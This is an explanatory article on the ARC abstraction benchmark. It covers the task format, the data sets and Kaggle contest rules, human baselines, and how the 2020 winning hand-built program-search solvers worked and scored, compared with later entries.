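# Kaggle program search on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus: what it scored, how language models compare, and what the puzzles measure

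## The puzzles, the contest rules and the two ways of solving them

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles that François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, published in 2019 to test whether a machine can work out a rule it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids, each paired with a transformed version, and the solver has to transform one more grid in the same way. People can solve most of the puzzles without training, but for several years computer programs could solve only a minority.

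The first contest on ARC ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts programming competitions. It offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the contests. The winning program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles without using a neural network. Its author had written a set of grid operations by hand, and the program searched for a combination of them that fitted the examples. Hand-built program search of this kind remained the dominant approach for about three years, until systems that used language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, overtook it in 2023 and 2024. It is still disputed how much either result reflects general abstraction, and the answer depends partly on what the puzzles require and what rules the programs ran under.

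The benchmark was later renamed ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence". The 2019 puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish them from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025.

### What a task looks like

An ARC puzzle, called a task, has a few demonstration pairs and one or more test inputs. Each demonstration pair is an input grid with its correct output grid. The same unstated rule links every input in a task to its output, and the solver must produce the outputs for the test inputs. Tasks have an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs and usually a single test input, according to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced ARC. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells and are typically about nine by ten. Each cell has one of ten colours, stored in the data files as the digits 0 to 9.

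ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a toy task with two-by-two grids, in which 0 stands for black, the background. The first demonstration input has a cell of colour 1 in the top left corner and three black cells, and its output is four cells of colour 1. The second input has a cell of colour 4 at the bottom left, and its output is four cells of colour 4. The third pair does the same with colour 6. The test input has a cell of colour 8 at the bottom right. The correct answer is four cells of colour 8, although no demonstration contains that colour and no demonstration input has its coloured cell in that corner.

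Real tasks are more demanding. In one of Chollet's examples, the solver has to extend a diagonal line until it hits a red obstacle, then make it rebound. In another, the solver has to count the shapes in a grid and pick the most common one.

The solver has to choose the output grid's width and height and the colour of every cell, with no list of answers to pick from. A single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Even the toy task's two-by-two grid can be coloured in 10,000 ways. For a 30-by-30 grid, *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) puts the number of possible answers at 10<sup>900</sup>, only one of which earns credit.

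### Core knowledge, and why the tasks are new

Any puzzle assumes that the solver knows something already. Chollet tried to restrict this to core knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for basic notions that people have from birth or acquire very early. He listed four groups of them:

- objects: cells of one colour or cells that touch form a thing, which persists when noise or another object partly covers it, and which can push or stop other things;
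- goals: some pairs look like the start and end of a purposeful process, such as finding a short path;
- numbers: counting, sorting by size, and adding or subtracting quantities up to about ten;
- geometry and topology: lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling, inside and outside.

The puzzles don't involve language, pictures of real things or facts about the world. Chollet thought that the second group might not be strictly necessary, and Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, count only the other three among ARC's assumptions. They also point out that the list is open-ended in practice, since even what counts as an "object" can depend on the rest of the grid. This makes it hard to write core knowledge down as code, which anyone building a search program by hand has to do.

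A high score on a familiar task may reflect long practice or the programmer's foresight more than an ability to handle something new. Chollet, who built a formal definition of intelligence on this idea, therefore wanted puzzles that nobody could prepare for, so each evaluation task has its own rule, and neither the system nor its developer should know the task beforehand.

### Four sets of tasks

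ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks in four sets, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page lists with their uses.

| Set | Tasks | Who has access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone | Building and training solvers |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone | Testing a solver during development |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | ARC Prize, and the companies whose models it tests | Scoring commercial models since mid-2024 |
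| Private evaluation | 100 | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | Ranking contest entries in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 |

A system's score on one set is weak evidence of what it would score on another, partly because the sets differ in difficulty. The training tasks are the easiest, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the public evaluation set has generally turned out easier than the private one. ARC Prize likewise expects higher scores on the public evaluation tasks than on the semi-private ones, and under its testing policy it accepts a gap of up to ten percentage points as normal.

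The sets also differ in how much a developer or a model may already know about them. The public tasks are on the open web with their answers. ARC Prize sends the semi-private tasks to commercial companies' servers each time it tests a model, and although the companies agree not to keep the data, the policy states that some leakage is possible. Even the private set has been in use for a long time. Chollet and colleagues estimate that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks by the end of 2024, and each score gave a small hint about what worked. The foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) therefore restricts record scores to the two unpublished sets.

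Even people who know the field well have mistakenly compared scores from different sets. In June 2024 the researcher Buck Shlegeris announced that his colleague Ryan Greenblatt had reached about 50% on ARC with the language model GPT-4o, against a previous record of 34%. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) that Greenblatt's score came from a sample of the public evaluation set and the 34% from the private set, so comparing them could not show which system was better.

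### The contest rules

Contestants on Kaggle never see the tasks that decide the result. They submit code that runs on a machine without an internet connection. Moskvichev and colleagues report that in 2020 a program could offer three output grids for each test input, and one exact match was enough. Chollet had proposed three trials to allow for slightly ambiguous tasks and for mistakes in filling in the grid. Since 2024 the limit has been two. A contestant's notes, *Business Understanding*, quote the 2024 rule, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page gives the same limit for 2026.

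Scoring also varies for tasks with several test inputs. Chollet's original rule gives credit for a task only if every output is right. Since 2024, Kaggle has averaged over the test inputs, so one right answer out of two earns half credit. Few of the published tasks have more than one test input, so the effect on a score is probably small.

The contest rules set tight limits on time and hardware. In 2024 a program had up to 12 hours on one P100, an older type of graphics processor, according to ARC Prize's *Day 1 Update*. That is about seven minutes for each of the 100 private tasks. The previous edition allowed five hours on a weaker processor. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the limit for the 2025 contest, which used ARC-AGI-2, as 12 hours on four L4 processors for 240 tasks, or three minutes a task.

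ARC Prize defends the limits by arguing that the contest should reward efficiency. Without an internet connection, contestants cannot call GPT-4, Claude or other commercial models, so these models have never competed on the private set under Kaggle's conditions. ARC Prize tests them separately on the semi-private set, where a single run may cost up to $10,000. The 2020 search programs and the best-known language models therefore got most of their official scores on different tasks and with very different amounts of computing power, which matters when comparing them.

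### Program synthesis and transduction

A solver can get from the demonstration pairs to an answer in two ways. In program synthesis, or induction, it looks for an explicit program that turns every demonstration input into its output, then runs that program on the test input. In transduction, it predicts the output grid directly, without writing down a rule. The toy task can illustrate both.

Program synthesis needs a domain-specific language (DSL), a set of ready-made grid operations, called primitives, with rules for combining them. Suppose the DSL has primitives for mirroring a grid, finding the colour of the one cell that is not black, and filling a grid with a given colour. The solver might first try "mirror left to right". This moves the coloured cell in the first demonstration input to the top right and leaves the other three black, which does not match the output, so the solver drops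 it. "Fill the grid with colour 1" reproduces the first pair but fails on the second. "Find the colour of the cell that is not black, then fill the grid with it" reproduces all three pairs, so the solver runs it on the test input and gets four 8s.

The solver can test programs on the demonstration pairs and throw out those that fail without using up a guess. But a wrong program can still pass. In all three demonstrations the coloured cell is in the left column, so a program that fills the grid with the highest colour number in that column fits them all. On the test input, where the left column is entirely black, it produces a black grid. In 2019 Chollet sketched a solver that would build candidate programs from a DSL, rank them by simplicity or likelihood and submit the answers of the top three. He warned that the simplest program to fit the demonstrations would often fail on the test.

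The other difficulty is search time. With 100 primitives there are 10,000 chains of two operations and 100 million chains of four, and Kaggle allows only minutes. Searching longer won't help if a puzzle requires a notion that the DSL has no primitive for and can't build from the others.

A transductive solver is usually a neural network. It reads the toy task as a string of digits, with the three demonstration pairs first and the test input last, then writes the answer, 8, 8, 8, 8, one digit at a time. What it has learned about filling grids is stored in its weights, the internal numbers that training sets, so nobody has to supply a primitive for each notion. But there is no program to check against the demonstrations, so if the network writes 8, 8, 8, 0, that check can't catch the mistake and the answer scores zero.

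The 2020 Kaggle winners relied on program synthesis. Language models can use either method, depending on the prompt. A model prompted for the output grid uses transduction, while a model prompted for a Python program that performs the transformation uses program synthesis, with Python in place of a hand-made DSL.

### How well people do

Accounts of ARC often put human performance close to 100%. This figure comes from a test of two people on the private evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* records that they scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task. Very little else about them is public. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, reasonably assumes that they were not a random sample. Their result is good evidence that the private tasks are solvable, but it doesn't reliably indicate what an ordinary person would score. Chollet and colleagues themselves list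 the lack of a proper human baseline on the hidden tasks among the benchmark's weaknesses.

Larger studies exist only for the public tasks, and they come from New York University. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested people on 40 tasks from the easier training set. Participants solved, on average, 80% of the tasks they were given. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, covered all 800 public tasks with 1,729 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Most participants received five random tasks from one of the two public sets, with three attempts at each, and about ten people tried each task. The average success rate was 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the public evaluation set.

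People's results varied widely. On the evaluation set, a third of the participants solved everything they tried, while a sixth solved nothing. Of the 946 people on that set, 242 did not finish. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average would have been 55.9% if all the missing attempts had failed and 68.9% if they had all succeeded. Still, 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person.

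The 64% and 98% results came from different people and different tasks. Either difference could help explain the gap, and no study has separated their effects. Nobody has published a crowd-worker result for the private set, on which the Kaggle programs got their scores.

People also score higher with more guesses. On the public evaluation set, LeGris and colleagues found that people averaged 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. The 60.2% figure is the closest comparison for a machine that has two guesses, as in every Kaggle contest since 2024, although people learned whether their first attempt was right before they made the second.

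## How the winning 2020 programs work

The top three entries of 2020 all built their answers from hand-coded grid operations and differed mostly in how they combined those operations. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won with a very fast search through short chains of operations. The second-place team used a genetic algorithm, which improves chains by trial and selection. The third-place entry included 32 small solvers, each for one type of task.

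### The first-place program

Wind wrote 42 functions in C++ and published them on GitHub as *ARC-solution*. Each function takes one grid and changes it in one way, for example by cropping it, recolouring it or filling in its shapes. Some functions have several versions, such as the one that erases a colour, which has a version for each of the ten colours. Counting every version separately gives 142 operations, according to Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, who describe the program in detail and adapted some of its operations for their own solver. Moskvichev and colleagues note that other operations rotate or reflect the grid, separate its objects from the background, or pick out the object with the most coloured cells. Xu, Khalil and Sanner (2022) report in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* that Wind arrived at this set by first solving 200 ARC tasks by hand.

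For each new task, the program tries chains of up to four operations on all the inputs at once, including the test input. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee call such a set of grids a piece. The search starts with the piece that holds the unchanged inputs. Each operation changes every grid in a piece to produce a new piece, so the test input goes through the same steps as the demonstration inputs. When the demonstration grids match their expected outputs, the piece also contains the program's answer to the test.

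### A search worked through

An invented puzzle with two demonstration pairs can show the procedure. As before, 0 is black.

```
         Demonstration 1    Demonstration 2    Test

Input    0 0 0 0 3          0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 5
         0 2 0 0 0          0 4 4 4 0          0 0 5 5 5
         0 2 0 0 0          0 0 0 4 0          0 0 0 0 0
         0 2 2 0 0          6 0 0 0 0          0 7 7 0 0
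         0 0 0 0 0          6 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0

Output   0 2                4 4 4              ?
         0 2                4 0 0
         2 2
```

The intended rule is to keep the largest object, crop the grid to it and mirror it left to right. Suppose the 142 operations include one for each step.

In the first round, the program applies every operation to the starting piece. "Mirror" gives three mirrored grids, each still five by five. "Erase colour 2" deletes the L-shape from the first grid and leaves the other two unchanged. "Keep the largest object" removes the single 3, the pair of 6s and the pair of 7s. None of the new pieces matches the two outputs, so the program stores them and carries on.

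In the second round, it applies every operation to each stored piece. One of the many results comes from cropping after "keep the largest object". Its grids now have the right size, but the shapes face the wrong way, so four of the six cells are wrong in the first demonstration and two of the six in the second.

In the third round, the program mirrors that piece, among other steps, and both outputs now match exactly. The test grid in the same piece has 5 0 0 in its top row and 5 5 5 in its bottom row, and it becomes a candidate answer. The program did not favor cropping as the second step. It found this answer by trying every available step.

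As with the toy task, a wrong chain may also fit the demonstrations. In both, the largest object is the only one that does not touch the edge of the grid. If the set of operations includes one that keeps only objects not touching the edge, a chain that starts with it also reproduces both outputs. On the test input, however, that chain keeps the two 7s and outputs a grid of two cells. Wind's program ranks its candidates by a measure of complexity and submits the top three, so it could submit both the right answer and this one.

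In practice, chains that fit the demonstrations often fail the test. Xu and colleagues ran Wind's program on 160 published tasks about objects, without the contest's time limit, and counted only its top-ranked answer. On tasks that involve moving objects, the program fitted all the demonstrations in 21 cases but got the test right in only 15. On tasks that involve extending objects or adding a pattern to them, it fitted all the demonstrations in 35 cases but got the test right in only 21. It therefore gave a wrong answer on at least 20 tasks where it had fitted every demonstration, though with three guesses it would probably have solved some of these.

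### How the search stays manageable

The number of possible chains grows by a factor of 142 with each step.

| Operations in the chain | Possible chains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 142 |
| 2 | 20,164 |
| 3 | 2,863,288 |
| 4 | 406,586,896 |

All chains of up to four operations come to about 409 million for a single task. A fifth operation would add almost 58 billion.

Many of these chains lead to the same result, and Wind's program takes advantage of this. Rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original, so extending that chain is pointless. In the invented puzzle, the cropping must come after "keep the largest object", but the mirroring can come first, second or third with the same result. Erasing the smallest object would do the same as "keep the largest object", because every input has exactly two objects.

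The program stores each distinct piece once in a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links from each piece to the pieces made from it, in which no path leads back to its start. If an operation produces a piece that is already in the graph, the program doesn't extend it again. This saves the most work when the duplicate appears early, because removing one piece after the first step eliminates up to 142 chains of length two, 20,164 of length three and 2.9 million of length four. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee put the finished graph at up to ten million pieces, or about one for every 40 possible chains. A chain of four also needs only one new operation, since the result of the first three is already in memory.

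Wind also reduced the computation by using only operations that take a single input, so none can, for example, lay one grid over another during the search. After two steps there can be as many as 20,307 pieces, which form about 206 million pairs. If even one operation accepted any two pieces, the search would have to try it on all of those pairs, and the results would form new pairs in the next round. The one-input restriction made chains of four operations practical.

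The code is also fast. When Xu and colleagues tested it, the program generated an average of 2.25 million distinct pieces in 77 seconds before it solved a task, or about 29,000 pieces a second. *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, a contestant's essay on the website of the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, describes the contestant's own search program, which was of the same general type but had fewer operations and was written in Python, a slower language. That program solved 20 training tasks but only one of the hidden evaluation tasks. The essay attributes the success of the top entries to large sets of hand-written operations and fast search code, and says that contestants had to develop both at the same time within three months.

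Xu and colleagues showed that a solver can also work with far less searching. Their program, ARGA, converts a grid into a network of objects and then searches for operations on those objects. It rules out some operations by comparing the demonstration inputs with their outputs. If no object changes position, for instance, it skips every operation that moves objects. With only 11 types of transformation and four basic ways of selecting objects, ARGA solved 57 of the 160 tasks, against 64 for Wind's program. It generated about 7,500 pieces per solved task, compared with 2.25 million for Wind's. ARGA was no faster, since it is written in Python, and took almost three minutes per solved task. The choice of tasks favours ARGA, because Xu and colleagues picked all 160 for their focus on objects and used some of them to develop it, while Wind's operations had to cover the whole of ARC.

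### Answers assembled from several pieces

Often no chain reproduces all the outputs. Wind's program then uses a second procedure, the greedy stacker, which tries to assemble the output from several pieces in the graph. It chooses a random subset of the demonstrations and looks for a piece that matches as many cells of their outputs as possible. It then looks for another piece that matches the cells not yet matched, and lays the pieces over one another with parts of them transparent. It aims to reduce the Hamming distance, the number of cells in which two grids differ, and is "greedy" because it takes the piece that looks best at each step.

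Suppose that a one-row input, 2 0 0 0, has the output 2 0 0 2. The unchanged input provides the 2 on the left, and the mirrored input, 0 0 0 2, provides the 2 on the right. Laying one over the other, with black (0) treated as transparent, gives the output. For the test input 0 5 0 0, the same steps give 0 5 5 0. The stacker thus makes up for some of what the program loses by using only one-input operations. Because it runs after the search, it can choose among finished pieces without multiplying the number of chains.

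A stack built from a subset of the demonstrations may not fit the rest, but its answer is sometimes still right. On the 62 object-recolouring tasks in Xu and colleagues' set, Wind's program fitted all the demonstrations on 23 but got the test right on 28. At least five of its correct answers therefore came from candidates that failed on some demonstration, and the stacker probably produced them.

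Before it searches, the program also renumbers the colours, and a separate module guesses the size of the output grid. Renumbering can make different grids look alike. In the invented puzzle, the largest object has colour 2 in one demonstration and colour 4 in the other, so no operation tied to a fixed colour can pick it out in both. If the program gave the most common colour after black the number 1 in every grid, an operation such as "keep colour 1" would work in all of them.

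Moskvichev and colleagues found that the first- and second-place programs both solved more tasks by also working on altered copies of them. Some copies have different colours, and others have every grid flipped along its diagonal, so that rows become columns. Flipping helps when a solver has an operation for only one direction. For example, a solver that could mirror grids top to bottom but not left to right would fail on the invented puzzle as it stands. In the flipped copy, the shapes need mirroring top to bottom, so the solver could find the answer there and flip it back.

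### The second-place program

The second-place team, which included Alejandro de Miquel Bleier, published its code as *ARC_Kaggle*. Xu and colleagues describe the team's approach as similar to Wind's, with an extra stage that prepares the grids before the search. Moskvichev and colleagues count 50 hand-written operations in the program, about a third as many as in Wind's. Fifty operations allow 6.25 million chains of length four, about one sixty-fifth of Wind's total.

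The team searched this space with a genetic algorithm. Such an algorithm starts with a collection of candidates, here chains of operations, and scores each by how well it does. It discards the weak ones, makes new candidates by changing or recombining the good ones, and repeats this many times. A chain that gets most of an output right becomes the basis for further attempts, and the algorithm can ignore large parts of the search space.

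Such a method needs partial solutions to score well, and on ARC they often don't. In the invented puzzle, "keep the largest object, then crop" is one step away from the answer, but on the first demonstration it gets four of the six cells wrong, as many as an entirely black grid of the same size. An algorithm that scored chains by the number of correct cells would score the two equally on that pair. Only the second demonstration would distinguish them, because there the cropped shape has two wrong cells and the black grid has four. Wind's exhaustive search doesn't have this problem, since it extends every distinct piece regardless of how close it looks to the answer, but it has to go through far more pieces.

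### The third-place team's solvers

Ilia Larchenko's GitHub repository *abstract_reasoning* describes one member's part of the third-place entry. That part has 32 components, called predictors, each of which handles one type of transformation. One predictor connects dots of a particular colour, another moves blocks towards a source of gravity, and another builds the output by joining parts of the input together. In one of Larchenko's example tasks from the corpus, parts of a mosaic-like picture are covered, and a predictor called ReconstructMosaic restores them.

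A predictor still has to work out the details of a task, such as which colour or which part of the grid matters. Larchenko's code does this by trying many descriptions of the same thing. It can describe a colour by its number, by its rank when the colours are sorted by how many cells they fill, or as the only colour in some corner of the grid. It also has several ways to describe parts of the picture, called blocks. A block may be the left half of the input, the largest connected object or the smallest rectangle around all cells of one colour, and further steps can rotate, resize or trim it. The code also uses masks, which are grids of yes-or-no values that can mark, for example, every cell of a given colour. It can combine two masks with "and" or "or", which Wind's one-input operations can't do directly.

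To solve a task, a predictor first lists every solution, in terms of these descriptions, that turns the first demonstration input into its output. It then does the same for the second pair and keeps only the solutions on both lists. It continues through all the pairs and stops if no solution is left. Otherwise, it applies each remaining solution to the test input.

In the invented puzzle, a predictor has to identify the colour of the object to keep. In the first demonstration, "colour 2", "the second most common colour" and "the second least common colour" all fit. In the second, the object has colour 4, so "colour 2" fails while the other two descriptions still fit. Neither of these depends on a particular colour, but the idea of ranking colours came from Larchenko.

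Every input in the puzzle has exactly three colours, so the second from the top is also the second from the bottom, and the two remaining descriptions are duplicates. When two descriptions pick out the same thing in every input, including the test input, Larchenko's code deletes one of them. It also stores each block only once, with a list of the ways to produce it. Larchenko explains that every new kind of description greatly increased the time and memory the code needed, so these savings served the same purpose as Wind's graph.

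Larchenko also allowed some predictors to ignore a demonstration. This helps if the demonstration contains a mistake, or if a task has two kinds of examples and the predictor can handle only one. In the second case, the answer is right only if the test input is of that kind. The option is useful in a contest, but with it the code sometimes answers without having found the full rule.

This part of the team's entry solved 138 of the 400 public training tasks and 96 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. Both sets were available while Larchenko was writing the code, so the numbers don't show how well it would do on tasks Larchenko had never seen. Larchenko developed the code gradually and often found that a change made for a difficult task broke the solution to an easy one. To catch such errors, Larchenko eventually had more than 100 automatic tests, most of them for tasks already solved.

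V. Golubev, who posted a preview of the third-place team's solution on Kaggle, used machine learning for tasks whose output is a rectangle cut from the input. According to Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, Golubev's method trained a decision tree, a simple model made of yes-or-no questions, on each task's demonstrations to predict where to cut. This method alone solved 7% of the private tasks.

### What the code contains and what it lacks

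The top entrants worked separately but wrote many of the same operations. The Weights & Biases essay lists the common ones: cutting out parts by colour, shape or location, recolouring them, checking for symmetry, and moving or copying objects. About twenty operations in Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's solver have names beginning with "ic", apparently for "icecuber", Wind's username. They show how specific Wind's set was, and include filling closed shapes, drawing a border around an object, joining objects of the same colour with a line, and choosing the object that differs from the rest of a group.

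The code thus contains Chollet's core knowledge as a list of ready-made operations. For each new task, the search finds on its own which operations to use and in what order, but it does not create concepts such as "inside" or "largest". The independent researcher Johan Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, takes the 2020 programs as a reminder that search can make up for a lack of learned knowledge. That is fair for tasks whose rules are short combinations of operations in the set. Wind was less impressed, and did not feel that the solution "brings us closer to AGI".

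Some rules call for an operation that nobody would think to include. In one task described in the Weights & Biases essay, every blue object gets orange squares above, below, left and right of it, and every red object gets yellow squares at its diagonals. People can see this quickly, but "add squares at the diagonals" is useful for hardly anything else. A programmer can break it down into more general operations, which makes the chain longer, or add it to the set as it is. The essay suggests that after enough such additions, an ordinary programming language would do better.

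Other rules depend on what counts as an object. Xu and colleagues show a task in which red columns have to move up until they hit a blue object. Some of the columns stand side by side, so an operation that treats connected cells of one colour as a single object will move them together, although each should move a different distance. The solver needs to treat each column as a separate object here, but another task may require the opposite. Xu and colleagues also show a task in which the solver has to colour grey objects red if they have six cells and blue otherwise, and one in which it has to extend single cells towards a green object until they touch it. Wind's program failed on two of these three tasks, though Xu and colleagues do not say which.

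In the task with the grey objects, the solver must check the size of each object and do one of two things depending on the result. A chain of operations that change the whole grid has no "if", so it can do this only if the set has a suitable operation, or if the stacker can combine a piece showing the red objects with one showing the blue objects. Lei, Lipovetzky and Ehinger (2024), in *Generalized Planning for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, tested a solver whose programs can contain conditions and loop through objects one by one. Of the same 160 tasks, 62 involve recolouring, and it solved 39 of these, against 28 for Wind's program. Its lead was much smaller on the 31 movement tasks (19 against 15) and the 67 tasks that involve extending objects or adding to them (23 against 21). Lei and colleagues attribute the recolouring result to conditions on size, shape and colour. The gap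 is largest where conditions should help most, but their solver also represents objects differently from Wind's, so conditions may not explain all of it.

Wind's program can fail even at copying an object. In a task by Moskvichev and colleagues, the solver has to copy a green and red object into a blue rectangle. One person who got it wrong put the copy in the right place but deleted the original, while the program's answer showed no sign of copying. Wind could have added an operation to fix this or any other single failure, but every addition makes the search larger. Going from 142 operations to 143 adds 11.6 million possible chains of length four to every task, and doubling the number of operations would multiply the number of such chains by 16.

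## Contest scores of hand-built program search, 2020 to 2024

Wind's program, which had 142 operations, solved 21 of the 100 hidden tasks in 2020, more than any other team's entry. The second- and third-place teams solved 19 each, according to *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)*, a community list of solvers and their scores. Among the other programs on the list, one by a programmer listed as Puzzlemaster solved 14, and one by Maciej and Michał Sypetkowski solved 8.

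### Why the published figures differ

Published accounts of the winning score differ. Moskvichev and colleagues give 21%, while Bober-Irizar and Banerjee write that no single system had passed 20%. Rounding may explain the difference, or the figures may count different things. Moskvichev and colleagues describe the 21% in one place as a share of tasks and in another as a share of test inputs. These shares are equal only if every hidden task has a single test input, and the organisers had not revealed whether any had more. If four of the 100 tasks had a second input, there would be 104 inputs, and 21 correct answers would be 20.2%.

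ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports a lower score for Wind's program on different puzzles. When the foundation ran the program again in 2024, the program scored 17% on the new semi-private set and 39% on the public evaluation set.

Chance could easily produce the difference between 21% and 17%, because a hundred tasks are a small sample of the puzzles that Chollet could have written. If a program can solve a share *p* of all such puzzles, its score on *n* of them has a standard error, or typical chance deviation, of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the program can solve 20% of the puzzles and is tested on 100, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. About 95% of the time, such a program would score between 12% and 28%. First and second place in 2020 were two points apart, which is half a standard error.

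The 39% score on the public set comes from 400 tasks, so its standard error is only about 2.4 points, and luck can't explain its 22-point lead over the semi-private score. ARC Prize lists several possible reasons why scores on the public set run higher. Models may have seen the answers in their training data, developers may have fitted their solutions to the public tasks, and nobody had checked that the sets were equally difficult. Wind's program has no training data, so either the public tasks are easier, Wind's operations suit them better, or both. The scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

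### What the programs solved together

Chollet told Moskvichev and colleagues in April 2023 that an ensemble of the first- and second-place programs solved about 31% of the 100 hidden tasks. Individually, the programs had solved 21 and 19. If the ensemble solved every task that either program could solve, then about 21 + 19 − 31 = 9 tasks were solved by both.

This sum assumes that combining the programs lost no right answers. Under the 2020 rules, each program could offer three output grids for a test input, but an ensemble of the two could also offer only three, so it had to discard some answers whenever the programs produced more than three between them. If it discarded a right one, the two programs together had solved more than 31 tasks and had fewer than nine in common. They therefore shared at most about nine, since Chollet's figure is approximate.

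If the two programs' successes had been unrelated, they would have solved about four of the same tasks (21% of 19). An overlap of nine would mean that some tasks were easy for both. Even so, each program solved at least ten tasks that the other missed, although both chained hand-written grid operations. The choice of operations and the search method evidently had a large effect on which tasks a program could solve, and a much smaller effect on how many.

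Only tasks that one program solved and the other missed can separate first and second place. Both programs solved nine of the same tasks, Wind's solved another 12, and its rival solved another 10. A fair coin tossed 22 times gives a split at least this uneven 83% of the time, so the result is no evidence that Wind's program was better at ARC puzzles in general.

Other pairs of entries worked nearly as well. *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)* reports that Phil Dhingra's ensemble of the first- and third-place entries solved 29 tasks. By the same calculation, at most 11 tasks were solved by both entries.

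The largest figure from 2020, 49%, is the share of the 100 hidden tasks that at least one team solved in the original competition. ARC Prize (2024) reported it in a letter on the results of its 2024 contest. The two leading programs together solved at least 31 of these 49 tasks, so the other 911 teams added at most 18.

The 49% figure counts every task that at least one team solved, and nobody could have entered a system that scored that high. With three guesses each, the 913 teams could offer up to 2,739 grids for a single test input, though many would be identical. A contest entry may submit only three, so it would have to pick the right ones without knowing the answers. Voting would work for tasks that many teams solved but would tend to lose those that only one or two solved. The 49% count avoids this problem because it uses the answer key. It also includes every lucky success and can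 only rise as more teams take part. It therefore measures how many tasks were within reach of some 2020 program, which bears on how much the benchmark itself can show.

ARC Prize describes all these teams as using "some variant of brute-force program search", which is slightly too broad because the third-place team's work included Golubev's decision tree. Other contestants experimented with neural networks, but the entries relied mostly on hand-written operations. GPT-3, a language model released later in 2020, failed the puzzles completely, according to the Weights & Biases essay.

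### The ARCathons of 2022 and 2023

Lab42, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Davos, revived the contest with Chollet as the ARCathon, held in 2022 and 2023. It used the same private tasks as the Kaggle contest. Michael Hodel, a prominent participant, created a domain-specific language called arc-dsl and used it to write a solution to each of the 400 public training tasks.

Hodel's arc-dsl showed that one set of primitives could express a very wide range of ARC rules. Yet *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)* lists it as solving only six hidden tasks, compared with 21 for Wind's program. Hodel could work out a training task's rule and write it down, while a solver has to find the program by itself. The hidden tasks may also require concepts that the 400 training tasks did not. An ensemble by Hodel solved 31 hidden tasks.

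*A Neurodiversity-Inspired Solver for the Abstraction & Reasoning Corpus (ARC)* (Ainooson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth-place entry of 2022, which uses a DSL with 76 hand-written operations. Fifty-one are simple steps such as trimming or rotating a grid. The other 25 use the demonstrations to fill in their own details. For example, "attract" works out which objects move towards which others, so a program can solve some tasks in a single line. The solver tries programs built from these operations for up to 700 seconds, or until it has found 200 that get at least one demonstration right. It then ranks those programs by how many demonstrations they get right and by length.

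Ainooson and colleagues deliberately looked only at the training tasks before writing all their operations. Their solver got 111 of the 400 training tasks (28%) and 45 of the 400 public evaluation tasks (11%). Larchenko, who had access to both sets, fell only from 138 to 96. Part of each drop must come from the evaluation tasks being harder, but the steeper drop for the team that had not seen them suggests that a hand-built solver's score depends a good deal on which tasks its programmer has studied. Ainooson's team placed fourth in an international contest even though its solver got only 11% of the public evaluation tasks.

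The best hand-built entries of these years were ensembles. *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)* lists Mehran Kazeminia's ensemble as solving 31 tasks and the team armo's as solving 29. ARC Prize counts armo's 2022 approach among the past winners. *Abstract Visual Reasoning Enabled by Language* (Camposampiero, Houmard and colleagues, 2023) reports that the top ensembles of hand-built searches scored up to 30% on the private set.

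| Hand-built solver | Hidden tasks solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Hodel's arc-dsl alone | 6 |
| Second place, 2020 | 19 |
| Third place, 2020 | 19 |
| Wind, first place, 2020 | 21 |
| Dhingra's ensemble of first and third place | 29 |
| Ensemble by armo | 29 |
| Ensemble of first and second place | about 31 |
| Hodel's ensemble | 31 |
| Kazeminia's ensemble | 31 |

The rise from 21 to about 31 therefore required no new kind of search. Combining the two leading programs of 2020, both published, was enough to match the best ensembles on the list. Each solver added after that helps less, because the ensemble already solves more of the same tasks and all the answers must fit within the same three guesses.

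A neural network had caught up with hand-built program search by 2023, when an early version of the system in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) took first place in the ARCathon. The record before the 2024 contest was 34% according to Mitchell's *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* and 33% according to ARC Prize, a difference of one task.

### The 40% entry of 2024

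The contest returned to Kaggle in 2024 with far more prize money and drew 1,430 teams. Agnis Liukis, who competed as "alijs", scored 40% with hand-built search, the best result for a single entry of this kind on ARC-AGI-1. His entry placed third in the official results, with the same score as Guillermo Barbadillo's (ARC Prize, 2024). The winning team scored 53.5% using a language model with test-time training.

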